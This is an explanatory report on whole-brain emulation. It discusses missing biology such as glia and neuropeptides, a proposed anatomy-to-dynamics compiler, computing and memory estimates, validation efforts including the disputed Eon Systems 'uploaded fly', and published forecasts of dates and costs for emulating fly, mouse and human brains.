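In Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, Renaud Jolivet argues that glial cells contribute to the brain's computation, have many different functions and change their own structure over time. He also concedes that there are no good computational models of what they do. Adding them would therefore require new biological research as well as a bigger simulation. Adjusting a model's neurons might still capture much of the effect of glia, in which case leaving glia out would make little difference.

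Barry Bentley argued that modellers underestimate signals that travel outside synapses. He said that in recordings of whole worms, only about 1% of the pairs of neurons with correlated activity were connected by a synapse. He also pointed out that most of the worm's receptors for signalling chemicals are on cells that have no synapse with the cells releasing those chemicals.

The 1% figure is less striking than it looks, because at most about 6% of neuron pairs have a chemical synapse. Biologists counted about 5,000 such synapses in the worm's original connectome, and its 300 neurons form almost 90,000 ordered pairs. Two neurons can also be correlated because a third drives both, or because a signal passes through a chain of cells. Bentley's point about receptors is harder to explain away, and so is the stimulation experiment by Randi and colleagues described earlier. In that experiment,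 many fast signals depended on a type of vesicle (a storage bubble) that releases neuropeptides, although modellers often assume that neuropeptides act slowly and can be left for later.

Biologists have begun to list these signals. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 types of receptor for them, and by 2023 researchers had identified 461 matching pairs. Worms rely heavily on such signals, so this evidence doesn't show how incomplete a synaptic map would be for a mouse.

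Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how circuits respond, so one wiring map can support several patterns of activity. A preserved brain may show which receptors a cell has, but not how dopamine levels varied over the animal's life. A model therefore needs rules for how the levels of these chemicals change and how they affect circuits.

Dmitri Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation proposed that a neuron is closer to a feedback controller, such as a thermostat, than to the device models usually assume, which receives inputs and computes an output. A controller's output affects what it senses next. In his theory, a neuron learns to control its surroundings from its own past inputs and outputs, without needing an error signal from elsewhere in the brain. If he is right, experiments on isolated neurons could mislead modellers, because they break the feedback loop that the neuron normally controls.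 The theory is still a hypothesis, and simpler model neurons have been enough to simulate the fly's feeding circuit.

More recordings won't necessarily settle these disputes. Kording and colleagues divide the work into a forward problem, calculating a circuit's activity from its known mechanisms, and an inverse problem, working out the mechanisms from the activity. The forward problem is comparatively easy, but the inverse problem often has many solutions, as with the connection strengths in the earlier example of two inputs that always fire together. Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed in 2004 that circuits with very different parameters can produce similar activity. In a model that leaves out glia or neuropeptides, wrong synaptic strengths could make up for the omission, and the model would fit the data until someone gave the animal a drug or stimulated a neuron.

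### Predicting a neuron's behaviour from labelled anatomy

In a 2026 paper, Kording and 24 colleagues propose measuring the mechanisms more directly. They want to build an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler", which would translate detailed images of brain tissue, including the positions of important molecules, into the parameters of a simulation.

Researchers would build it in four steps:

1. Stimulate neurons and synapses in living tissue, or alter them with drugs or genetic changes, and measure how they respond.
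2. Preserve the same tissue and image its structure and molecules, probably with expansion microscopy.
3. Train a machine-learning model to predict the measured responses from the images.
4. Apply the trained model to tissue that nobody has recorded, and use its predictions to run a simulation.

The compiler would give each parameter a range instead of a single value, because two synapses that look identical in the images may differ in strength, and the simulation should reflect that uncertainty. The ranges could also depend on conditions, such as whether dopamine levels are high.

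This approach is attractive because nobody has to record a whole brain. Researchers would only need to learn how its components behave, and could then use the compiler wherever they have images. Kording and colleagues point out that the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles about every seven years, while imaging is improving much faster. In their rough comparison, a dollar bought about 100 million voxels from a standard electron microscope in 2018 and 100 billion from a fast light microscope in 2024. The two kinds of image differ in resolution, so this comparison exaggerates the progress for connectomics.

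The training data do not yet exist. The authors think a useful compiler would need paired measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse, in several conditions each, but they give no total or budget. For example, measuring 100 synapses per condition, in five conditions, for 300 classes would require 150,000 measurements. Conventional electrical recording from single cells is slow and takes skill, so a project this large would depend on automated optical methods that are only now approaching the necessary speed.

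AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, is their main precedent. They argue that its success depended more on a large standard dataset and good tests than on a particular type of AI model. The compiler is harder to build. AlphaFold's developers could use protein structures that other scientists had spent decades collecting, and a protein's shape is a better-defined target than the behaviour of a synapse, which changes with its recent activity.

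The paper proposes testing the compiler on the response of a single synapse, the firing of a single cell and the activity of a circuit, using drugs or stimulation that were not part of the training. It suggests starting with the retina, because experimenters can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out, and biologists know its cell types well. If the method fails there, according to the paper, the programme fails. A second test would check whether molecular labels improve predictions in the worm, whose wiring has been known for decades.

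They list several possible problems. Counting a synapse's receptors doesn't reveal how many are working. Some important chemical changes may disappear after death or be invisible to current labels. A compiler trained on one species or brain region may fail on another, and small errors in millions of parameters may add up. Artificial neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding in their parameters, but nobody knows whether brains do. Glia and signals that diffuse between cells may leave too little trace in the images.

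Eleven of the proposal's 25 authors also wrote or advised on the 2025 report, so the report's similar strategy is not independent support. But the retina test could prove them wrong at modest scale, long before anyone pays for a mouse brain. Few other proposals in the field include such an early, small-scale test.

### Models that cannot learn

The fly and worm models keep their connection strengths, or weights, fixed while they run. The AI strategy memo mentioned earlier calls this a "frozen-weights" approximation. Such a model can respond to current input and may retain information for a while by keeping neurons active, but it can't form lasting memories. It also can't learn new skills, whereas many people with severe amnesia can.

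The two models that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate hardware needs have the same limitation. Neither includes long-term plasticity, though the more complex one includes the short-lived weakening and strengthening of synapses described above.

Equations for learning do exist. A common one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse according to which neuron fired first:

Δ*w* = *A* · exp(−Δ*t*/*τ*) if the sending neuron fired first
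Δ*w* = −*B* · exp(−Δ*t*/*τ*) if the receiving neuron fired first

Δ*w* is the change in the synapse's strength, Δ*t* is the time between the two spikes, *A* and *B* set the size of the change, and *τ* is a few tens of milliseconds. A synapse becomes stronger if it seems to have helped cause a spike and weaker if its signal came too late. Real synapses also respond to how often neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts, so modellers have added rules for groups of spikes and for calcium entering the cell.

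Researchers mostly derive the rules for how synapses change from laboratory experiments that last minutes or hours and use artificial patterns of stimulation. They know much less about changes over days in a behaving animal, which involve gene activity and new proteins. Neurons also form and remove synapses over that time. Ideally, researchers would measure all the molecules in a synapse, let the animal learn something, and measure them again. Electron and expansion microscopy can't do this because they require dead tissue. Slices of living brain tissue allow repeated measurements, but they lack the sleep, hormones and natural activity that affect learning.

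Adding a poor learning rule could be worse than adding none. The simplest rules strengthen any synapse whose two neurons are active together. This makes the neurons more likely to be active together again, so the synapse keeps getting stronger without limit unless the modeller adds something to stabilise it. A model that learns by slightly wrong rules could drift further from the original brain every day, while a small error in a frozen model stays the same. People on drugs such as benzodiazepines have trouble forming new memories but can still talk and move, which suggests that learning can be disturbed without stopping everything else.

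The compiler is also supposed to predict plasticity, but Kording and colleagues doubt that a snapshot contains enough information, since plasticity depends on a synapse's history. However, the rules of plasticity are probably similar across individuals, even though the wiring differs, so modellers hope they will need to work out the rules only once for each species.

### How much computing a brain needs

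How much computing power an emulation requires is unknown because researchers still disagree about how much detail it must include. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Recent estimates span a narrower range, mainly because they assume simple models of neurons.

Schons gives figures for models with the simplest neurons, running in real time. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

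| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1–3 petabytes |
| Operations per second | 5–10 petaflops | About 10 exaflops |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | About 20 | About 20,000 |

The report he co-wrote gives the same memory requirement for a mouse but only about 0.1 petaflops, 50 to 100 times less. That figure follows from multiplying 70 million neurons by 300,000 to 4 million operations per second each, which gives 0.02 to 0.28 petaflops. Neither source explains the difference.

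The most likely explanation is how often the model updates its synapses. At 4,000 connections per neuron, a mouse brain has about 280 billion synapses. A conventional simulation updates every one of them 10,000 times a second (every 0.1 milliseconds). At two or three operations per update, that comes to 5.6–8.4 petaflops, close to Schons's figure. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire four times a second, it needs 2,500 times fewer synapse updates, and most of the remaining computation goes to simulating the neurons themselves.

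The discrepancy has little effect on the number of chips needed, because memory is the tighter limit. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough for their mouse model, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Holding 1–2 terabytes would take four to seven of them.

Memory is also slow. To update a synapse, a chip has to fetch several numbers, do very little arithmetic with them and write the results back, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. The problem has worsened because peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

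The links between chips matter because neurons on one chip connect to neurons on many others. In a conventional simulation, the chips must exchange spikes before any can start the next step. For a brain running in real time, this has to happen up to 10,000 times a second. Michael Andregg, then at the computing company Fathom Radiant, told the Oxfordshire workshop that estimates of the computing power needed for emulation often overlook communication. He estimated that networking equipment costs $10 for each gigabit per second, and expected the overall requirements to fall within five to ten years.

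The Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons hit this limit. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. Schons attributes the delay mainly to communication between the 14,000 processors. The team simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would take ten hours at the slowest speed.

They also had to simplify the brain drastically. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. With 16 gigabytes of memory per processor, the whole machine had about 4.7 bytes per synapse, enough to store roughly one 32-bit number. The neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire models with four types of receptor, and only excitatory neurons could have long-distance connections.

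The wiring was based on brain scans that divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing about two million neurons on average. The scans measured the density of neurons in each cube and the probability of connections between cubes, and the computer generated the rest. The team tuned the model until its activity resembled scans of a person looking at pictures. The correlation was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. Countless different wiring diagrams could produce the same average activity over two million cells, so the match is almost no evidence that the individual connections are right. The run was still an achievement in computing at the scale of a human brain. An earlier simulation of a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, had run 578 times slower than real time.

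Event-driven computing would reduce the traffic as well as the arithmetic. Intel has already built a large system, Hala Point, from chips designed for it, known as neuromorphic chips. Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, 16 times as many as a mouse, but its 128 billion synapses are less than half the mouse's 280 billion. But the savings shrink when many neurons fire at once. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons also change continuously, so a computer simulating them can't skip the time between spikes.

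Nor does it reduce the memory needed, because a silent synapse still has to be stored. The strategy memo estimates that a human emulation with plasticity would need 3–5 petabytes and 10,000 to 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those numbers don't agree:

- 3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips
- 5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

Only the top of the memo's range of chip counts would provide the 3–5 petabytes of memory it estimates are needed. The 20,000 chips in its central estimate would hold 1.6 petabytes, and 10,000 would hold 0.8, so the modellers would have to compress the data or leave out many of the synapses. With 288-gigabyte chips, 3–5 petabytes would fit on about 10,400 to 17,400. That much memory allows 18 to 30 bytes, or five to seven ordinary numbers, for each of the roughly 164 trillion synapses in the human neocortex. If further detail at the synapse turns out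 to matter, the total would increase.

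## Testing whether an emulation is correct

Even with enough chips and memory, researchers would have to test whether their model works the way the brain does. Carboncopies (2025) points out that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, not even one with a few hundred neurons. The field also doesn't agree on how to validate one. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria first among the challenges they expect to shape the next phase of research.

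### Why realistic behaviour proves little

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual fruit fly that walks under the control of a worm's brain. The team simulated the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* and connected them to a model of a fly's body. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The team then used deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to train a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. Training rewarded this network for copying the leg movements of real flies.

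The model combined a worm's wiring, which stayed fixed, with an added network that did all the learning. It produced a highly realistic walk, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour faithfully without reproducing any of the biology behind it.

*The digital sphinx* states that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but it does not report testing one. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked for this control, or for a version with the worm's connections shuffled. Two of them noted that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits may have contributed something useful. One asked how the team would have known the model was meaningless if they had not built it that way. Anyone who puts a fly's connectome into a fly's body has the same difficulty telling whether the model is meaningful.

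Matching average activity is weak evidence that an emulation is correct, because different firing patterns can produce the same average. If ten neurons together fire 50 times a second, each could be firing five times a second, or one could be producing all the spikes while the others stay silent. This is why the Fudan simulation's close match to brain scans revealed so little about its individual connections.

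### Harder tests

A better test uses recordings that the modellers did not use to build the model, as ZAPBench does. The test's difficulty depends on which recordings they hold back. Brain activity often changes little from one second to the next, so a model that predicts no change can score fairly well over short periods. Predicting the response to an unfamiliar stimulus is much harder.

Predicting the effects of a perturbation, such as a drug or a silenced neuron, is an even harder test. Kording and colleagues want researchers to agree on such tests and register them publicly before anyone announces results, so that nobody can choose a flattering measure afterwards. They also want to score how well a model's uncertainty estimates match the data. If the model gives a 90% confidence range for each synapse's response, about 90% of the measured responses should fall inside their ranges.

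Errors can also build up when the model is put in a body, because each mistake changes what the model senses next. But the digital sphinx shows that a trained connection between brain and body can hide those errors. Modellers can check for this by shuffling the brain's wiring and running the simulation again. If the behaviour persists, the original wiring was not responsible for it.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing both the neurons and the person in a human emulation. Tests of the neurons would compare the intervals between spikes, the correlations between cells and the network's response to stimuli. Tests of the person would include standard psychological measures of planning, language and memory, along with questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the original person's results, so an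 emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

Both authors work at Carboncopies. They acknowledge that nobody has established which tests are necessary or what score would be good enough, and they consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. Being uploaded might itself change someone's personality, so they suggest running the first tests immediately afterwards.

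### The February 2025 workshop

Carboncopies devoted a one-day online workshop to the problem in February 2025. Its central question was how to turn detailed brain data into working models, and how to know when those models are correct. The programme in Carboncopies' *Welcome to the Brain Emulation Challenge* lists five main speakers:

- Philip Shiu presented the Berkeley fly model.
- Janne Lappalainen presented his model of the fly's visual system.
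- Konrad Kording explained why it is so hard to infer a brain's mechanisms from its activity, and argued that the field may need molecular measurements.
- Razvan Marinescu, who applies machine learning to medical images, described MRI simulators that a computer can adjust automatically to fit real scans.
- Randal Koene, co-founder of Carboncopies, argued that modellers should define their goal, choose a suitable level of detail, and then test and revise repeatedly.

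According to Carboncopies, participants broadly agreed that the ability to validate models rigorously had replaced the availability of data as the main bottleneck. Carboncopies organised the workshop and also used it to introduce its own validation project, so its summary is weak evidence of opinion in the wider field.

Carboncopies announced the Brain Emulation Challenge workshop as the first of two. The second does not seem to have taken place, since the foundation's home page, *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, still presents the first as its latest online workshop.

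### Synthetic brains with known answers

The project that the workshop introduced is the Brain Emulation Challenge. If a laboratory reconstructs a circuit from real tissue, nobody can check the result against a complete description of the original, because none exists. The organisers want to get around this by building the tissue themselves. Carboncopies (2024) and later accounts describe the procedure as follows:

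1. The organisers generate a small neural circuit in software and give it a function, such as recalling a whole pattern from a fragment. One program grows the neurons' branches, and another selects and adjusts the synapses until the circuit performs the function.
2. They embed the circuit in artificial tissue and simulate the experiments that a laboratory would carry out. This produces electron microscope images, calcium imaging and electrode recordings, with adjustable amounts of noise and other defects.
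3. Entrants receive the data but not the circuit. They reconstruct it with their own methods and submit a working model, including the neurons' positions and parameters.
4. The organisers score the model mainly on whether it performs the hidden function. They also compare its structure and activity with those of the original.
5. Entrants receive a report on their errors, improve their methods and try again. Later levels use larger and more realistic circuits.

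The Challenge seems not to have launched, so it has no results. In mid-2024 Carboncopies said the launch was a few months away and hoped to find money for prizes. In December 2025 the launch was still approaching. Carboncopies' *Challenge Level 1* lists all the data as in preparation and has question marks in place of the sample volume and image resolution. The download links for Level 2 do not work yet.

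Succeeding on the first level would be much easier than succeeding on a real brain. The first level's tissue contains very few neurons, of only two types, and no glia or blood vessels. Each neuron has a cell body and an axon but no dendrites, the branches that receive most signals in a real neuron. A single synapse joins each connected pair. Entrants therefore won't face many of the problems of real tissue, such as tracing a dense tangle of branches or working out how a signal changes on its way to the cell body.

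Later levels would be more realistic, but they could still include only the mechanisms the organisers know about and have programmed. If they left out neuropeptides, a method that ignores neuropeptides could get a perfect score but fail on a real worm, whose neurons rely on them heavily. The software is also open source, so entrants could look up the equations that govern its neurons, which nobody can do for a real brain.

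Carboncopies accepts that success on synthetic tissue does not guarantee success on biological data, but argues that it would still remove major sources of ambiguity and make a method much more trustworthy. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* compares the project to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that let computer vision researchers compare their methods on the same task. The comparison is a good argument for shared tests but not for synthetic ones, because ImageNet consists largely of real photographs.

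The Challenge would be most useful for ruling methods out. A method that cannot recover a circuit with two types of neuron and one synapse per connection has little chance of working on a mouse brain. The organisers could also apply the same methods to well-studied living tissue, such as the retina, to check whether those that perform best on synthetic data also make the best predictions there.

### Reading a memory from a wiring map

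Another test is to look for a known memory in a preserved brain. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains after death, jointly run Aspirational Neuroscience, an awards programme for this research. In November 2025, at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in San Diego, they gave awards for four papers, with $25,000 going to each paper's first author. A $100,000 grand prize is still available for the first team to decode a "non-trivial" memory, or another learned function, using only a static map of synaptic connections.

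Interest in the awards is growing. The organisers had held similar events in 2019 and 2023, but this one drew far more people than its 115-person room could hold. The expert panel included Michal Januszewski of Google and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio. Carboncopies hopes someone will win the grand prize within a few years.

The organisers have not yet settled what counts as non-trivial, but statistical confidence can't be the only criterion. Suppose researchers train ten flies to avoid one of two smells, and a colleague works out from the wiring maps alone which smell each fly learned to avoid. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024, so this would be convincing evidence that the maps contain the memory. Yet the colleague would have read only one bit from each brain. Identifying which of 1,024 routes a mouse had learned would require reading ten bits from a single brain, which seems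 much closer to what people mean by reading a memory.

Panellists also discussed whether a winner would have to reconstruct the circuit that the brain itself uses to read the memory, and how to define the pattern of synapses that stores it. In response, the two foundations are writing example studies for several animals to show what could qualify. The Brain Emulation Challenge is supposed to supply a synthetic version of each example so researchers can try their methods before using real tissue.

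Living tissue can also provide a known answer. In 2026 the foundations' journal club discussed an experiment by Zaccaria and colleagues, who strengthened the connections between lab-grown neurons by using light to make them fire together. Because the experimenters create this simple memory themselves, they know what a decoder should find. Such tissue could be a useful step between testing in software and testing in a whole animal.

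A grand prize winner would provide strong evidence that wiring maps preserve at least some memories, and high-fidelity emulation depends on this. It would not show that a running model could use those memories. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might depend on molecules missing from the map, or the decoding method might be poor.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 a short video from Eon Systems started a public dispute about validation. In it, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean itself as virtual dust builds up, and then eats. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called it "a real uploaded animal". In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) also claimed that the fly's behaviour was 91% accurate, but acknowledged that it could not form long-term memories.

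Two days later Eon Systems published a technical explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and the NeuroMechFly body, which has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body.

The brain model controls the legs only indirectly. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's team chose a handful of them to control actions such as turning, walking forwards and grooming, and set by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. Separate controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies, then produced the leg movements. The team compares this approach to predicting a car's motion from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

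Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that this arrangement hides the brain model's faults. The controllers can turn badly timed signals into a smooth step, and the virtual world is so simple that there may be only one sensible action at any moment. The neural activity shown beside the fly in the video is also misleading, because it comes from the visual model, whose effect on behaviour Eon's team calls somewhat "decorative".

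Neuroscientists interviewed for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) were also unconvinced. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report with the code and enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School wanted Eon to compare the virtual fly with real data using clearly defined measures. He added that the virtual fly does not fly and that the 91% figure remained unexplained.

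The figure probably comes from Shiu's 2024 study, where it was the share of the brain model's predictions that were correct. The model had no body at the time, so if that is the source, the figure doesn't measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

The model includes neurotransmitters and the strength of connections, but only as estimates based on images of the brain. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University therefore overstated one of the objections when he said that the model lacked crucial details such as these.

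Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge put the criticism to him. He said that uploading comes in levels and that this was not a perfect replica of a fly, but that he and his collaborators thought it was conscious "in a limited sense". Others at the company were more cautious. The technical post calls the fly a platform for research and demonstration, and says that it does not prove that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the fly was not a full copy and said he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or "embodied model".

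Eon's brain model comes fairly close to a minimal brain emulation:

| Condition | Eon's brain model |
|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | Unclear. Eon gives about 140,000, but Shiu's original model had about 127,000, or 91% |
| Accurate connectome | Largely met for chemical synapses, but gap junctions are missing |
| Diversity of cell types | Doubtful. Neurons differ in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit, but not in their electrical properties |
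| At least point neurons | Met |
| Timescale of spikes | Met within the brain model, though it exchanges signals with the body only every 15 milliseconds |

The model would therefore be a borderline case even if every criticism of the video were correct, because the conditions concern what a model contains, not how accurate it is. "Uploaded animal" is a much stronger claim because it suggests a copy of an individual. The Verge points out that the virtual fly combines data from several animals, so it could not have kept the memories or habits of any single fly.

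The digital sphinx weakens the evidence from the video but doesn't settle how much Eon's brain model contributes. Brunton's team trained a network to extract leg movements from whatever activity the worm's neurons produced. Eon's team instead used neurons that biologists had already linked to particular actions, and the original brain model had correctly predicted some of the links between taste and feeding. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He may well be right about walking, which the controllers supply, but it is less obvious that a random network would also make the fly groom when dust reaches its antennae and eat when it tastes sugar.

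Eon could test this by shuffling the connectome and leaving everything else unchanged, but its technical post reports no such test. Another possible test concerns the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's model shows this pattern. Nobody designed the demonstration's controllers to produce it, so finding it would be better evidence for the brain model than realistic walking. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and will ask for comments.

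### Data or validation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says the field's main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, whereas Carboncopies says it is validation. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from their using the same words for different things.

When Carboncopies says that data are no longer the bottleneck, it mainly means wiring maps. It concedes in the same newsletter that detailed recordings from living brains are still hard to collect, and these are among the data that Zanichelli and colleagues most want. Carboncopies also overstates how complete the maps are by crediting ZAPBench with a full zebrafish connectome. ZAPBench consists of activity recordings, and the zebrafish connectome is still a draft.

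"Validation" also has two meanings. Carboncopies wants to validate methods, by checking whether a procedure for turning brain data into a model recovers a circuit that the organisers already know. Synthetic tissue suits this purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues want to validate models, by checking whether a particular model predicts what a living animal's neurons and body do. That takes recordings and perturbation experiments, so a shortage of data also limits validation. Kording, who spoke at the Carboncopies workshop and advised on the 2025 report, combines the two positions. He and his colleagues say the bottleneck is shared "calibration data", meaning measurements of structure and function from the same tissue, along with agreed benchmarks.

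Researchers still disagree about what to fund first. Synthetic tests are much cheaper than animal experiments, and they could reveal that a popular method fails even with perfect data. But they cannot show whether an emulation needs glia, neuropeptides or some other detail, because the organisers decide what the artificial tissue contains. Zanichelli and colleagues consider that question central and want to answer it with complete datasets from worms, zebrafish and flies. The case for spending most of the money on data is stronger, because more recordings would help both to build models and to test them. A working first level of the Challenge would still be useful, since it could expose bad methods before laboratories spend years collecting data for them.

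## The dates and costs the assessments give

Published dates for the first human brain emulation range from 2028 to 2125. The earliest comes from a talk at the 2023 Oxfordshire workshop. The latest is the median answer in a survey of neuroscientists, which Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie describe in *What are memories made of?* (2025). In October 2025, the median forecast for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question on the public prediction platform Metaculus, was November 2073.

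The table lists the main estimates in chronological order. Where a source gives a number of years instead of a date, the date in the table is the year of the estimate plus that number.

| Source | Model | What counts as success | Cost | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert McIntyre, Nectome (2023) | Human | Uploading a human brain | Under $100 million for the scan | 2028 | Experiments on simpler brains first |
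| David Dalrymple, Oxford (2023) | Human | Uploading a human brain | No limit | Before 2040 | Unlimited funding |
| Robin Hanson (2023) | Human | Emulations cheap enough to employ | Not given | "Next century" | None given |
| Oxfordshire glia group (2023) | Brain with its non-neuronal cells | Physiologically accurate model | $3 million for a first attempt | 2073 | None given |
| Rao (2024) | High-fidelity human | Connectome, function and efficient running | $2–4 billion | 2034–2039 | New imaging and modelling methods |
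| Rao (2024) | Low-fidelity mouse | Model of behaviour and neural activity | $20 million or more | 2028 | More recordings |
| Rao (2024) | Low-fidelity human | Model of behaviour and neural activity | $1–2 billion | 2031 or 2044 | More recordings |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024 survey) | Worm, mouse, human | Same internal causes, indistinguishable behaviour | Not asked | 2045, 2065, 2125 | None |
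| Metaculus (October 2025) | Human | Emulation "in full" | Not asked | 2073 | None |
| Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) | Under a million neurons | Faithful model of the whole brain | Low hundreds of millions | "Within the decade" | A dedicated project |
| Schons (2026) | Fly or larval fish | Accurate, well-validated model | About $100 million | 2029–2034 | Funding and better data |
| Schons (2026) | Mouse | Convincing generic model | About $1 billion | 2030s | Success with a small animal |
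| Schons (2026) | Human | Generic model | Tens of billions | Late 2040s | Success with a small animal |
| Allen Institute (2026) | Fly, larval zebrafish | Full emulation | Not given | 2029–2034 | None given |
| Allen Institute (2026) | Human | Model that behaves for the same reasons as a brain | "Unprecedented" | A few decades away | None given |

### Estimates from the workshops

McIntyre's five-year forecast ends in May 2028. According to the Foresight Institute, he argued that transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, could learn the brain's "structural language". He also thought researchers could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. Schons's estimate for the first human connectome is a thousand times higher. McIntyre's date is almost certainly wrong, because the largest dense map of a mouse brain still covers about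 one cubic millimetre.

Dalrymple, known online as davidad, called his talk "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines". The ten years were an assumption about AI, which set a deadline for uploading. His own estimate appears in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion that also included Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart. The discussion quotes him as saying that the plan might produce human uploads before 2040, "maybe even faster, given unlimited funding".

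The plan relies on expansion microscopy, with fluorescent labels to identify the receptors at each synapse. AI would fill in parameters that the images do not reveal. Researchers would test each step on slices of human brain and on organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from human cells. A thin organoid is transparent, so a laboratory could record all its live neurons, then scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. This would give quick feedback without a whole animal.

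The discussion also includes an argument that such a scan would need to capture only synapses and membranes. People react in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, a chemical can cross a synapse but cannot diffuse much further. Any other fast signal must be electrical, and voltage differences in brain tissue occur only across membranes. The argument covers fast thinking but not learning, which also depends on slower chemistry and gene activity. Even for fast thinking, the scan would have to measure the density of each of the many kinds of protein in membranes, probably including dozens that affect signals differently. One participant put the chance that these proteins would be a blocker at about 70%, against about 30% for glia.

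Hanson's "next century" could mean the next hundred years or the 22nd century. He was mainly interested in what an economy of cheap emulations would look like, so his date is a premise more than a technical forecast. The fifty-year estimate for a model with glia is based on the technical judgement that biologists know too little about these cells to model them soon.

The Berkeley workshop produced more detailed figures a year later, but they don't always agree with each other. Rao gives one set in a table comparing the approaches and another in summaries of what each working group presented:

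| Model | Cost in the comparison table | Cost in the group's summary | Time in the comparison table | Time in the group's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity, non-mammal | – | $2.5–10 million | – | 2–4 years |
| Low-fidelity mouse | $20 million or more | $5–10 million | 4 years | – |
| Low-fidelity macaque | $100 million | – | 5–6 years | – |
| Low-fidelity human | $1–2 billion | – | 7 years | 20 years |
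| Mouse connectome | – | $30–400 million | – | 2–5 years |
| High-fidelity human | $2–4 billion | "Billions" for the connectome | About 10 years of research, about 5 of construction | 5–15 years for the data |

Rao calls the figures ballpark estimates, meant only for comparison. They differ most on the low-fidelity human model, for which one estimate is seven years and another is twenty. The group's summary refers to "comprehensive" modelling of a human, so the seven-year figure may be for a cruder model, but Rao doesn't explain the difference.

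Rao's headline estimate of ten years for a high-fidelity human emulation may also be too short. The comparison table lists ten years for developing the methods and five for building the first emulation. If construction has to wait for the methods, the total is fifteen years, which moves the date from 2034 to 2039. The same table suggests that X-ray imaging of expanded tissue could reduce the cost to $10–20 million, but that is the cost of building a specialised X-ray beamline, not an emulation.

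The high-fidelity estimate has not held up well. Freeman and Zanichelli, who were in the working group that made it, later wrote a 2025 report with Schons that led to much higher figures. The cost in its summary is $10 billion or more for a human project, and Schons's date is eight to fifteen years later than the group's. The later estimates deserve more weight because they followed more than a year of research, while the group's came from a two-day meeting.

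### Schons's estimate for three brains

Schons gives the most complete set of dates and costs. He bases them on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology, and describes the mouse and human figures as optimistic. He then adds error margins: easily ten times the cost, with ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. This gives:

| Model | Optimistic estimate | With his error margins |
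|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | About $100 million, 2029–2034 | None given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion, 2030s | Up to $10 billion, 2040s |
| Human | Tens of billions, late 2040s | Hundreds of billions, late 2060s to late 2090s |

The margins of error are all on the side of later and more expensive projects. The late 2040s are therefore near the early end of his range, and quoting that date alone overstates his confidence.

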